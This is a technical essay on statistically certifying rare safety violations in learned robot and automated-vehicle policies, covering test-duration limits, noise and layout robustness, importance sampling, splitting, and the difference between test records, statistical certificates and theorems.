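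Showing by testing alone that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about three million hours without a failure, at 95% confidence and assuming a constant hazard rate. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a hundred robots would need almost three and a half. The stricter end of level d, 10⁻⁷ per hour, takes ten times as long. Three million hours is 216 million 50-second episodes, or 21,600 times as many as GS and colleagues ran for each policy and condition.

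The comparison gives a sense of scale, but level d applies to a safety function, such as a circuit that stops the arm when a laser scanner detects a person nearby, so a learned policy does not necessarily have to meet it. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. Engineers estimate the rate of these failures largely from component failure data, the circuit's layout and its ability to detect its own faults. The policy that decides where the arm moves is separate from this function, and a designer can assume that it may command any movement.

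This separation makes the policy's violation rate much less critical. If the scanner and the stop work, a policy that heads towards a person once every 46 hours causes a stop each time and no injury. An injury requires the stop to be out of order at that moment, so injuries from this cause occur at most about as often as the stop develops dangerous failures. The function protects only against hazards it can detect. For example, a scanner that detects people near the arm does not protect anyone from a heavy part that the gripper throws across the room.

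### Why testing alone runs out

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were concerned with even lower failure rates, such as those required for flight controls. They considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A single failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They class rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as only "moderate reliability", and level d falls in that range.

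They also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to repair the software after each failure and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, removing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

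The other is redundancy. For example, three versions of a program, written by separate teams, can vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions, the program runs once a second, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour, a million times higher. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

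The same doubt applies to a policy with a learned safety filter. If both networks learned from the same simulator, and it never contained a reflective floor, both may fail on one. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 episodes, but the true rate of joint failure could be as high as 1%. A team has to measure joint failures directly, which takes as many episodes as testing the combined system.

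Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so showing with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. If the manufacturer changed the software during that time, the driving record would be weaker evidence about the updated car.

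Engineers can supplement testing with evidence from proofs, design rules and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much such evidence would have to contribute. In the simplest version of their model, evidence from before the test has the same effect as b hours without a failure, and the median time to the next failure after a clean test of t₀ hours is b + t₀. A team that wants a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 must start with evidence worth 999,000 hours, so the test makes almost no difference to the conclusion.

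They found weaknesses in each source of that evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all five of its previous products, and nothing else is known about it, the rule of succession gives only an 86% chance that it succeeds on the next. That calculation also assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are. A proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

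In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reported that their earlier conclusions still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged each outcome was correct. For a learned policy, these are doubts about the simulator and the cost function, and running more episodes does not reduce them. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that they had set a fixed number for it.

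People have drawn opposite conclusions from these arguments. Some engineers think that failure probabilities are meaningless for design faults, and that asking for them encourages self-deception. Others argue that because the test is impossible, certification should rest on good practice alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing of software but also cautions that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability because it is useful to learn from a calculation, before deployment, that there is little ground for confidence.

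Their position is the more convincing one for learned policies. Following good practice in training does not establish how often a policy fails, and someone still has to decide whether to release it. The calculation also helps to divide the work between the task policy and a separate stop. Testing can establish that the task policy has no more than about one violation in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours without a violation, or just over four days with 30 robots. A separate stop with its own evidence can handle the much lower rates required to protect people. Evidence is still lacking where no such stop is possible, as with a car that is dangerous to halt in fast traffic. For such systems, Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly accepting a less demanding requirement, at least early in the system's life, and treating that as a public decision about acceptable risk.

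### Noise, delay and new layouts

Longer testing in the original environment provides no evidence about conditions that environment never produces. GS and colleagues therefore repeated their tests under changed conditions. They added random noise to the policy's sensor readings, to its actions, or to both. They scaled the noise to the range of each reading or action, used strengths of 0.05 and 0.10, and ran 10,000 episodes for every combination. An episode again counted as a unified failure if the robot failed its task or exceeded a cost of 100.

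The table gives their results for the two TRPO-Lagrangian policies that passed without noise, using noise from a normal distribution.

| Task | Noise | Task failure | Safety failure | Unified failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal | none | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% |
| | actions, 0.10 | 0.87% | 2.14% | 2.96% |
| | sensors, 0.05 | 30.95% | 11.20% | 38.89% |
| | both, 0.10 | 63.05% | 15.09% | 68.15% |
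| SafetyAnt | none | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| | actions, 0.05 | 13.04% | 0.08% | 13.12% |
| | sensors, 0.05 | 91.98% | 0.00% | 91.98% |
| | both, 0.10 | 92.52% | 0.00% | 92.52% |

On SafetyPointGoal, unified failure rose from 2.9% to 68% under the strongest noise. Most of this increase came from episodes in which the robot did not reach the goal but kept its cost within 100, which made up 53% of the total. Safety failures also became about seven times as common. Noise in the actions made almost no difference, so sensor noise caused nearly all of the increase in failures.

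The SafetyAnt results matter more for a zero-violation record because this walker had no violations in its original 10,000 episodes. With the weaker sensor noise it still had none, but it failed its task in 92% of episodes, and its average reward fell from 2,863 to −52. It apparently hardly walked, which would keep it under the speed limit. Judged by violations alone, plain PPO would also look safer with the faulty sensor, because it exceeded the cost budget in 98% of its episodes without noise but had no safety failures with the same noise.

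Milder disturbances, which left the walker able to walk, did produce violations. With noise of strength 0.05 added to its actions, the walker had eight violations in 10,000 episodes. In a separate test with small bounded errors in the sensor readings, it had 48. Both rates are low, but neither was evident from the original record.

GS and colleagues call these bounded errors adversarial, which suggests an attacker who looks for the most harmful error. On SafetyPointGoal, however, bounded errors of up to 0.06 left the unified failure rate near 3%, while uniform random noise of strength 0.05 raised it to 25%. If both used the same scale, an attacker with a limit of 0.06 could have copied that noise. Either the scales differed or the attack was weak, so passing this test is poor evidence of protection against a capable attacker.

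The tests of delays and physical changes covered only SafetyCar, a task in which a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. The next table shows the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's results on that task.

| Change | Task failure | Safety failure | Unified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% |
| actions delayed by five steps | 1.63% | 2.62% | 4.20% |
| mass and friction both 25% lower | 1.79% | 3.51% | 5.25% |
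| physical properties varied at random, strongest setting | 1.78% | 3.57% | 5.25% |
| "mild" change of layout | 14.10% | 4.81% | 18.91% |
| "hard" change of layout | 11.10% | 4.70% | 15.80% |
| sensor noise, 0.05 | 69.21% | 14.17% | 74.06% |

The paper's detailed results do not support the claim in its main text that this policy is unreliable under delay. The policy narrowly failed the 5% test without a delay but passed with a delay of one, two or five steps when there was no other noise. Its average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6 with the longest delay, so it may have had fewer safety failures because it made less progress. Changes in mass and friction also had little effect.

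A new layout caused far more failures. For this policy the extra failures were mainly missed goals, but for plain PPO the safety failure rate rose from 20% to 91% under the "mild" change and to 68% under the "hard" one. A tester therefore cannot assume that a policy that copes with the "hard" change will also cope with the "mild" one. These results, like those from the noise-free tests, come from only one training run per algorithm.

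### What a certified operating domain covers

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. GS and colleagues build one from test results by including every setting where the upper bound on unified failure is at most 5%. The bounds for each policy and disturbance type hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. For the SafetyPointGoal policy, the domain under random noise includes action noise up to 0.10 but no sensor noise. For the walker under normally distributed noise, it contains only the noise-free setting.

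If every episode in service matches one of the certified settings, the failure probability is at most 5%, or one episode in twenty, however often each setting occurs. This guarantee is useful because the customer does not have to know those proportions in advance, but it holds only for the simulator, episode length and cost budget used in the test.

The certificate does not cover settings between those tested. On SafetyPointGoal, unified failure was 2.9% without sensor noise and 39% at a noise strength of 0.05, and the tests do not show where between them it rises above 5%. The passing settings also do not always form a continuous region. The SafetyCar policy passed when physical properties varied at the second-strongest level but failed at weaker levels, including no variation. Its true failure rate is probably close to the threshold at all of these levels, so which ones passed was a matter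 of chance.

The domain also excludes combinations that nobody tested, such as a delay in a new layout, and disturbances of a different form. Random noise that changes at every step partly cancels out over time, but a camera knocked out of position produces the same error at every step of every episode until someone notices.

A deployed robot may leave its domain without anyone knowing. If b is the upper bound on failure inside the domain and q is the share of episodes outside it, then the overall failure probability is at most

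(1 − q)b + q,

because every episode outside the domain might fail. For the walker without noise, b is about 1%. If its sensors are noisy in 3% of episodes, the overall bound is 4%, and three-quarters of it comes from conditions the certificate does not cover. Lowering it requires either tests under sensor noise or a monitor that detects the noise and stops the robot, and the monitor then needs evidence of its own.

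## Searching for rare violations instead of waiting for them

A policy that violates a constraint once in 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 random test episodes without a violation. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that dangerous events are scarce and the situations that could produce them vary in many ways. In a simulator, the evaluator can create dangerous situations on purpose by choosing where the obstacles stand and how noisy the sensors are. Violations then happen much more often than they would in use, so the evaluator has to correct for this when estimating their probability in use.

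### Drawing hard situations more often

Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur, then gives each one a smaller weight. Let P(s) be the natural probability of a situation s, and Q(s) the probability with which the evaluator draws it. The estimated violation probability is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(sᵢ)vᵢ, with w(s) = P(s)/Q(s),

where vᵢ is 1 if episode i contains a violation and 0 otherwise. If a situation comes up 500 times as often in the test as in nature, each violation there counts for 1/500. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some probability to every situation in which a violation can happen.

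Suppose that one episode in 1,000 starts with an obstacle right in front of the robot. The policy hits the obstacle in 1% of these close starts and never hits anything otherwise, so p is one in 100,000. An evaluator runs 10,000 episodes and makes half of them close starts. Each close start gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of the close starts end in a collision, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14% of its value. Random testing would need about five million episodes to be as precise.

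The evaluator in this example knew which situations were risky, but with a learned policy, a second network often has to predict them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning to walk over uneven ground. A failure meant a fall, a hard knock, getting stuck or running out of time. The network scored 10,000 terrain shapes, and the test sampled the risky ones more often. From about 120,000 weighted episodes, the paper estimated that the original policy failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes.

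At that rate, 120,000 random episodes would have contained about 43 failures. The weighted test contained at least 681, because an improved system succeeded in that many episodes of the same test where the original policy had failed. But the network used to weight the test also selected the improved system's training data and controlled when that system switched between two policies. Terrain that the network wrongly rated as safe would therefore be scarce in both the training data and the test.

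Unequal weights also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common measure of this is

effective n = (Σw)²/Σw²,

which equals n when all the weights are the same. In a test with a physical arm that put a banana on a plate, He, Tian and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials with an effective n of only 12.44.

### No violations under the wrong distribution

Suppose another evaluator is so sure close starts are the problem that 99.9% of the test episodes begin with one. This policy handles close starts perfectly but hits something in 1% of ordinary episodes. Only about ten of the 10,000 test episodes are ordinary, so there is a 90% chance that the test contains no collision. In that case, every term in the sum is zero, so the estimate and its sample variance are both zero. Random testing with 10,000 episodes would have produced about 100 collisions.

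The estimator is still unbiased. In the remaining 10% of such tests, a collision with a weight of 999 raises the estimate to 10% or more, so the estimates average 1% over many tests. But an evaluator who runs the test once will probably get an estimate of zero.

A valid upper bound must account for the largest possible weight, W. If q is the violation probability under Q, then p is at most W × q. After n episodes without a violation, the rule of three bounds q at 3/n, so p is at most about 3W/n. The bound here is 30%. In the earlier example, where half of the episodes were close starts, W is just under 2, so 10,000 episodes without a violation would give a bound of 0.06%, twice the bound from random testing.

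The advantage of importance sampling comes from the violations it finds. Weights average 1 under Q, so W is at least 1, and importance sampling cannot improve on 3/n when a test finds no violations unless the evaluator has other knowledge of where violations can occur.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, keep the largest weight, W, small with a defensive mixture. They draw from the risky distribution with probability α and from the natural one otherwise, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). They then apply the empirical-Bernstein bound to the weighted outcomes. With no violations, that bound is about 8.6W/n at 95% confidence, almost three times the simple bound of about 3W/n. With violations, it can do much better. In a simulation of a car that braked less sharply than its designers had assumed, it approached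 the true failure probability faster than the exact binomial bound from random tests did.

A test can also find many violations and still miss most of the risk. Suppose random sideways pushes on a walking robot follow a normal distribution, and the robot falls if a push exceeds 4.5 standard deviations from the left or 4 from the right. An evaluator who knows only about the falls from the left centres the test on pushes of 4.5 standard deviations from that side. After 10,000 episodes, the estimate is about 3.4 falls per million pushes, with a standard error of about 2%. The true rate is 35 per million, but the test would include a dangerous push from the right less than once in 10¹⁷ episodes.

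In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result and warn that the usual diagnostic checks do not reveal the error. They instead train a classifier to mark out a region that contains the whole failure region, and estimate the probability of that larger region. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability if any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That assumption is plausible for the strength of a push, but not for every change in conditions. For example, plain PPO had more safety failures under GS and colleagues' "mild" change of layout than under their "hard" one.

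Long episodes add another difficulty because the weights multiply from step to step, like the action ratios in *SPoRt*. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that a defensive mixture at each step does not limit this product. If each step's weight can reach 2, the weight of a 100-step episode can reach 2¹⁰⁰. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing once, at the start, whether to run the whole episode with natural or altered noise. With even odds, the episode's weight is at most 2.

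### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A robot cannot touch an obstacle without first coming close to it. Multilevel splitting uses this to write the probability of a collision as a product of larger probabilities. If D is the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during an episode, and L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K are decreasing distances that end at contact, then

P(D ≤ L_K) = P(D ≤ L₁) × P(D ≤ L₂ | D ≤ L₁) × … × P(D ≤ L_K | D ≤ L_K₋₁).

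Suppose the robot comes within 1 m of an obstacle in a tenth of its episodes, within 50 cm in a tenth of those, and that the proportion is again a tenth at 20 cm, at 5 cm and at contact. The probability of a collision is then one in 100,000 per episode. The evaluator runs 1,000 episodes from the usual starts and saves the simulator's state whenever the robot comes within 1 m. The next 1,000 runs continue from those saved states with new random noise, and the evaluator repeats this for each distance. If the runs at each stage are independent, these 5,000 runs estimate the collision probability with a standard error of about 21% of its value. Random testing would need about 2.2 million episodes for the same precision.

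In a deterministic simulator, continuing from a saved state only repeats the episode, so the evaluator has to make small random changes to the starting conditions and keep those that bring the robot closer to failure. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied a version of this to automated driving, setting the levels during the test by discarding a fixed fraction of the samples at each stage. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) showed that, in an idealised version, reaching a failure of probability p takes ln(1/p) moves on average. For a one-in-100,000 failure, that is about 12 moves, compared with an average of 100,000 random draws, although each move may take several simulations.

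Unlike importance sampling, splitting can improve on 3/n even if it finds no collision. If none of the example's 1,000 runs from within 5 cm ends in contact, the last factor is at most 0.3%. The robot comes within 5 cm in one episode in 10,000, so the upper bound on the collision probability is about 0.00003%, ignoring the uncertainty in the earlier stages. Five thousand random episodes without a collision would give a bound of 0.06%.

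This bound requires the final runs to be a fair, independent sample of close approaches. If they all descend from three early episodes, they may represent only three ways of getting close. Nearly all approaches within 5 cm may come from the robot creeping up to an obstacle and stopping, while the real danger is that it does not see the obstacle and approaches at full speed. If the early stages contain no such case, the later ones will not either. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, like importance sampling, can underestimate the failure probability without any visible sign.

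### What the margin adds to a yes-or-no result

Evaluators can also record the smallest distance to an obstacle in ordinary test episodes. Suppose two policies each complete 1,000 episodes without a collision, but one always stays at least 40 cm from every obstacle and the other often comes within 1 cm. An engineer would worry much more about the second policy. Other margins are possible too. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) computes a score for how close a car comes to breaking a formally written traffic rule.

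The margin supports one new claim without further assumptions. If the closest approach in 1,000 independent episodes was 3 cm, then with 95% confidence the robot comes closer than 3 cm in at most 0.3% of episodes. To conclude from the same episodes that collisions are rarer than that, the evaluator has to assume something about the tail, the part of the distribution below the smallest distance in the sample.

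Extreme-value theory offers a standard form for the tail. For a small enough distance u, it approximates the probability of a collision by

P(D ≤ 0) ≈ P(D < u) × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. D must be able to fall below zero, for example by measuring how far the robot would have overlapped the obstacle. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−u/σ).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 episodes came within 20 cm and that σ is 4 cm:

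| Shape ξ | Estimated probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.034% |
| 0.2 | 0.16% |

With 50 close approaches, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, which is too large to tell these three values apart. One of them implies that the robot never hits anything, and another implies a collision every 640 episodes.

The formula also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses in the sample. If the robot usually keeps its distance but fails to detect glass, its near misses with wooden crates can't be used to estimate how often it will hit a glass door. Margins are therefore better for comparing policies and guiding a search than for certifying a very low violation rate.

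### A learned predictor of failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave an early demonstration that random testing can miss failures in learned agents. They studied a simulated car that must not hit the wall of a race track and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. Because a finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough training data, they trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

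They then used the predictor for importance sampling. The best sampling distribution is proportional to √f(x) × P(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure from starting condition x. The square root appears because the same starting condition can lead to failure on one run and success on another.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
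| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first-failure results are medians over five agents, and the failure-rate results are at 95% confidence. Random testing of the median humanoid would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than its training took. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions.

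The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Uesato and colleagues could check this because they also ran millions of random episodes to measure the true failure rates. A team studying much rarer failures cannot run enough random episodes to check, so it may underestimate the failure rate without knowing it, as Arief and colleagues describe. Replaying starting conditions that had caused failures in training often found failures quickly too, but it found none for one humanoid because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

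### Two searches on a commercial truck

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for automated trucks in simulation. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driver model collided in 40% of random tests, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 such tests.

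The researchers then tried two searches. Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the position errors. The agent receives a reward for choosing likely errors and a penalty if the episode ends without a collision. The penalty is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new sequences from it and repeats the process. Both searches need the margin between the vehicles as a guide, because there were no collisions to learn from at the start.

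| Method | Training episodes | Test episodes | Collision rate | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | none | 2,000 | 0% | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The last column is the log probability density of the error sequences under the noise model. Its average is about 1,380 lower for adaptive stress testing than for diffusion-based sampling, which makes the sequences from adaptive stress testing about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely if all the sequences are equally long. Adaptive stress testing also kept finding variations on a few patterns, and some of the errors it added were unnecessary for a collision. The diffusion model's sequences were about as likely as random noise.

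Neither collision rate estimates how often the truck would crash, because both depend on how the search chose the errors, and Warner and colleagues did not reweight either rate into a probability. The results show that collisions were possible under a noise model that had produced none in 2,000 random episodes. The searches also gave engineers specific error patterns to work on. Averaged versions of the patterns from adaptive stress testing caused collisions again in every scenario the researchers tried.

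### What a failed search leaves open

One violation, whatever method found it, refutes the claim that a policy never violates its constraint, as long as the situation can occur. It does not refute the claim that p is below 1%, because the situation may be extremely rare.

A search that finds no violations does not by itself bound p, because it may have spent every episode on one kind of obstacle. Dietrich and colleagues note that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the space in which failures occur. The search does bound p if it would certainly have found any violation within a set of situations that makes up a known share of natural use. If that share is 99.9%, then p is at most 0.1%. An exhaustive test of a deterministic system can meet this condition, but a learned search rarely does.

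A team can test a search on policies with known failures. If the search finds a failure in all five policies tested, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar policies whose failures it would miss is still 45%, the same as the bound from five clean training runs. The bound applies to a new policy only if that policy fails in similar ways, which the team cannot check until it has found the policy's failures.

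The simplest way to keep a valid bound is to divide the test episodes between a search and random testing. If a team uses 5,000 episodes for each on the same policy and neither finds a violation, the random half gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the violation rate. That is twice the bound from 10,000 random episodes, but the search gives the team a much better chance of finding a rare violation that it could fix.

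### Whether the failures are realistic

Engineers often object that searches find failures that would never happen. A search with enough freedom can make another car swerve into the truck at the last moment or feed the planner nonsensical sensor data, and the resulting collision is weak evidence of a flaw in the planner. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, therefore searches for failures that are varied and behaviourally plausible.

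A more general way to handle implausible failures is to weight them by likelihood. The search can reward likely disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does, or the evaluator can reweight the failures afterwards so that an implausible one adds almost nothing to the estimated probability of failure. Rewarding likelihood is not always enough, since the search on the truck still settled on extremely unlikely errors. Reweighting is stricter, but it only works if the evaluator can calculate probabilities under the sampling distribution.

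Both replies depend on the noise model, and a poor model can make realistic failures look impossible. Warner and colleagues based theirs on a limit that the sensors should meet rather than on measurements, and they summed the log-likelihoods of the errors at each step, which treats the errors as independent. A knocked camera produces a constant error, but under a model with independent errors, a constant error of two standard deviations over 100 steps is about 10⁶⁵ times less likely than a typical random sequence.

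Some collisions may also be unavoidable. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and blamed the other five on the planner. But the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time to collision had fallen below their warning level 2.24 seconds before impact. Braking at the earlier moment might have prevented some of the "unavoidable" collisions.

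## Benchmark reports compared with safety guarantees

A paper on safe reinforcement learning may contain test results, a confidence bound and a proof, and use the word "safe" for all three. They support different claims, and a reader who confuses them will overestimate how much is known about the policy.

### Records, certificates and theorems

An observed record is a count, such as "no contact with a hazard in 1,000 episodes". A statistical certificate uses the count to bound the violation probability p in episodes that nobody ran. Under a stated distribution, p is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. A theorem rules out violations if its assumptions hold.

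| Statement | What it covers | What would count against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | the episodes that ran | a mistake in the count | every other episode |
| Certificate | episodes from the stated distribution, apart from a share of up to ε | a violation rate clearly above ε in a new sample | which episodes fail, how badly, and what happens under another distribution |
| Theorem | every case that meets the assumptions | a violation in a case that meets all of them | whether this robot meets them |

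If the robot hits a hazard the day after the test, the record is still true. A certificate with an ε of 1% is also still plausible, because it allows an average of one violation per hundred episodes. The certificate would be hard to defend if 1,000 new episodes contained 20 violations, since a policy with a p of 1% would have 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. But a single collision shows that the robot fails to meet at least one of the theorem's assumptions, unless the proof contains an error.

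### A theorem about a table, tested with a network

Rao and colleagues prove a safety theorem and then test JointSAC, which approximates the algorithm in the proof with neural networks. The theorem is about a table with one value for each combination of state, action and disturbance, where a disturbance is something like a push. The value of an entry is

Q = (1 − γ) min(r, g) + γ min(r + Q′, S).

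Here r is the reward and g is the safety margin, which is negative in an unsafe state. Q′ is the expected value of the best next action against the worst next disturbance. S estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on under its current policy. Because S caps the value, an action that leads to danger gets a low value no matter how much reward it earns.

The theorem also uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbances. A table is well sorted if, for every state in the kernel, actions that are sure to keep the robot in the kernel have values of zero or more, and every other action has a clearly negative value under at least one disturbance. Rao and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a well-sorted table stays well sorted and a nearly well-sorted one converges to a well-sorted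 one. A robot that starts in the kernel and follows a well-sorted table never leaves the kernel.

This result guarantees safety once training is close to a safe policy. It does not show that training will get that close from an arbitrary start. The proof that the policy also earns the highest possible reward assumes that training ends up near a well-sorted table.

The experiments depart from the theorem in at least four ways:

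- The simulated robots have continuous states and actions, so a network replaces the table. An update that corrects the value of one state also changes the values of others and can push a dangerous action above zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee.
- The network starts untrained, with no reason to be nearly well sorted, and training stops after a finite number of updates, while the theorem describes the limit.
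- The theorem needs a large scale factor K on the safety margin. For the best task performance, K = (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)m) is enough, where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest safety value that a well-sorted table allows in the kernel. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.1, that is 1,010. Nobody knows m for a simulated walker, and a large K can make training unstable, so Rao and colleagues tune it by hand.
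- The theorem covers every permitted sequence of disturbances. The tests use a trained adversary, which may not find the worst one.

If all the assumptions had held, every episode would have had a cost of zero. Four of the eleven tasks had a positive mean cost, so at least one assumption failed on each of those four. On one of them, a single policy apparently fell in about one episode in six. The safety filter that Rao and colleagues used for comparison also had a positive mean cost, 0.35, on a walking task, although such filters can carry strict guarantees when engineers build them on prior knowledge of the system.

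Rao and colleagues claim separately that the converged policy is safe in theory and that the networks have near-zero violations in tests. Combining these claims into "a provably safe method with near-zero violations" would be a mistake, because the proof does not cover the policies that ran in the tests.

### A certificate for the training data

A valid certificate can apply to something other than the policy. Haroon and Fleming write that they certify the training set, not the policy, and they measure the policy's cost separately. Their certificate limits the unsafe share of the selected training trajectories to 25%, so a certified selection of 400 could include 100 unsafe ones.

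A policy trained only on safe data can still exceed its cost budget. One baseline in the paper's comparison imitates only trajectories that stayed within the budget. Its policies had a mean cost of 37 against a budget of 20 on the Swimmer task, and 33 against a budget of 25 on PointButton2. An imitating policy makes small errors, which can carry the robot into situations that the training data never covered.

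The procedure issued certificates on only four of the fifteen tasks. The policies were within budget on average in all four, but also in eight of the eleven tasks without a certificate. A buyer evaluating a policy should therefore look at the tests of the finished policies. The certificate is useful to someone who must judge a large set of recordings but can label only 200 of them.

### How sampling leads to a certificate

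Scenario optimisation is a method for choosing a design from random samples and bounding how often it will fail. Suppose an engineer has to decide how far from an obstacle a robot should start to brake. The engineer simulates 1,000 random approaches and picks the shortest distance that would have prevented every collision. That distance gives zero collisions on the 1,000 approaches, but only because the engineer used them to choose it.

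A theorem that Campi and Garatti published in 2008 gives a valid bound anyway. It applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. If the design has d adjustable numbers and satisfies all N independent scenarios, the chance that it fails in more than a share ε of new scenarios is at most

β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The braking distance is a single number, so d is 1 and only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which is also the formula for a test with no violations. With 1,000 scenarios, the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence. With ten adjustable numbers instead of one, it rises to about 1.6%, because a more flexible design can fit the sample more closely.

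*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) applies the same formula to a policy that was already trained and fixed. A second version of the formula, which matches the Clopper-Pearson bound, can certify a policy even when some runs contain violations. From about 10,000 simulated runs, with a β of one in ten million, the paper obtains an upper bound of 0.9% on the violation probability of its "safe" base policy. With no violations, the bound would have been 0.16%, so about 45 of the runs must have contained violations.

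Campi and Garatti's theorem does not cover neural network training, which is not a convex problem. Even if it did, a network with 10,000 weights would need more than a million scenarios to support a limit of 1%. The practical alternative is to train the network, freeze it, and then test it on newly drawn scenarios.

### A verified region 224 times as large

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this kind of sampling into training. They want a controller together with a region of starting states from which it is safe, and they make the region as large as they can:

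1. Start with a region for which a mathematical proof exists.
2. Train a network on starting states from the region. The training method tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that score better.
3. Freeze the network and test it on new scenarios, each with a random starting state and random disturbances. If any scenario breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward, add it to the training scenarios and return to step 2.
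4. If the network passes, stretch the region along one axis and repeat. If no network passes for the larger region, go back to the last one that worked and leave that axis alone.

The initial region is an ellipsoid, the set of states s with sᵀPs ≤ 1 for a suitable matrix P. The proof for this region assumes a simple linear controller and a linear model of the robot. In that model, sᵀPs falls at every step, so a robot that starts inside the region stays inside. The proof does not account for nonlinear effects, modelling errors or disturbances.

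The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. Most of the difference comes from the number of dimensions. Cartpole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, and a region's volume is multiplied by the stretch along each axis. If the factors are ratios of volume, the quantity the method maximises, the average axis became about 57% longer in both cases.

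The two regions also rest on different evidence:

| | Initial region | Enlarged region |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | linear | neural network |
| Evidence | proof for a linear model | sampled runs in a simulator |
| Scenarios covered | all that fit the model | at least 99%, with 99% confidence |
| Duration | unlimited | a fixed number of steps |

The neural network has no proof even inside the initial region, because the proof there is about the linear controller.

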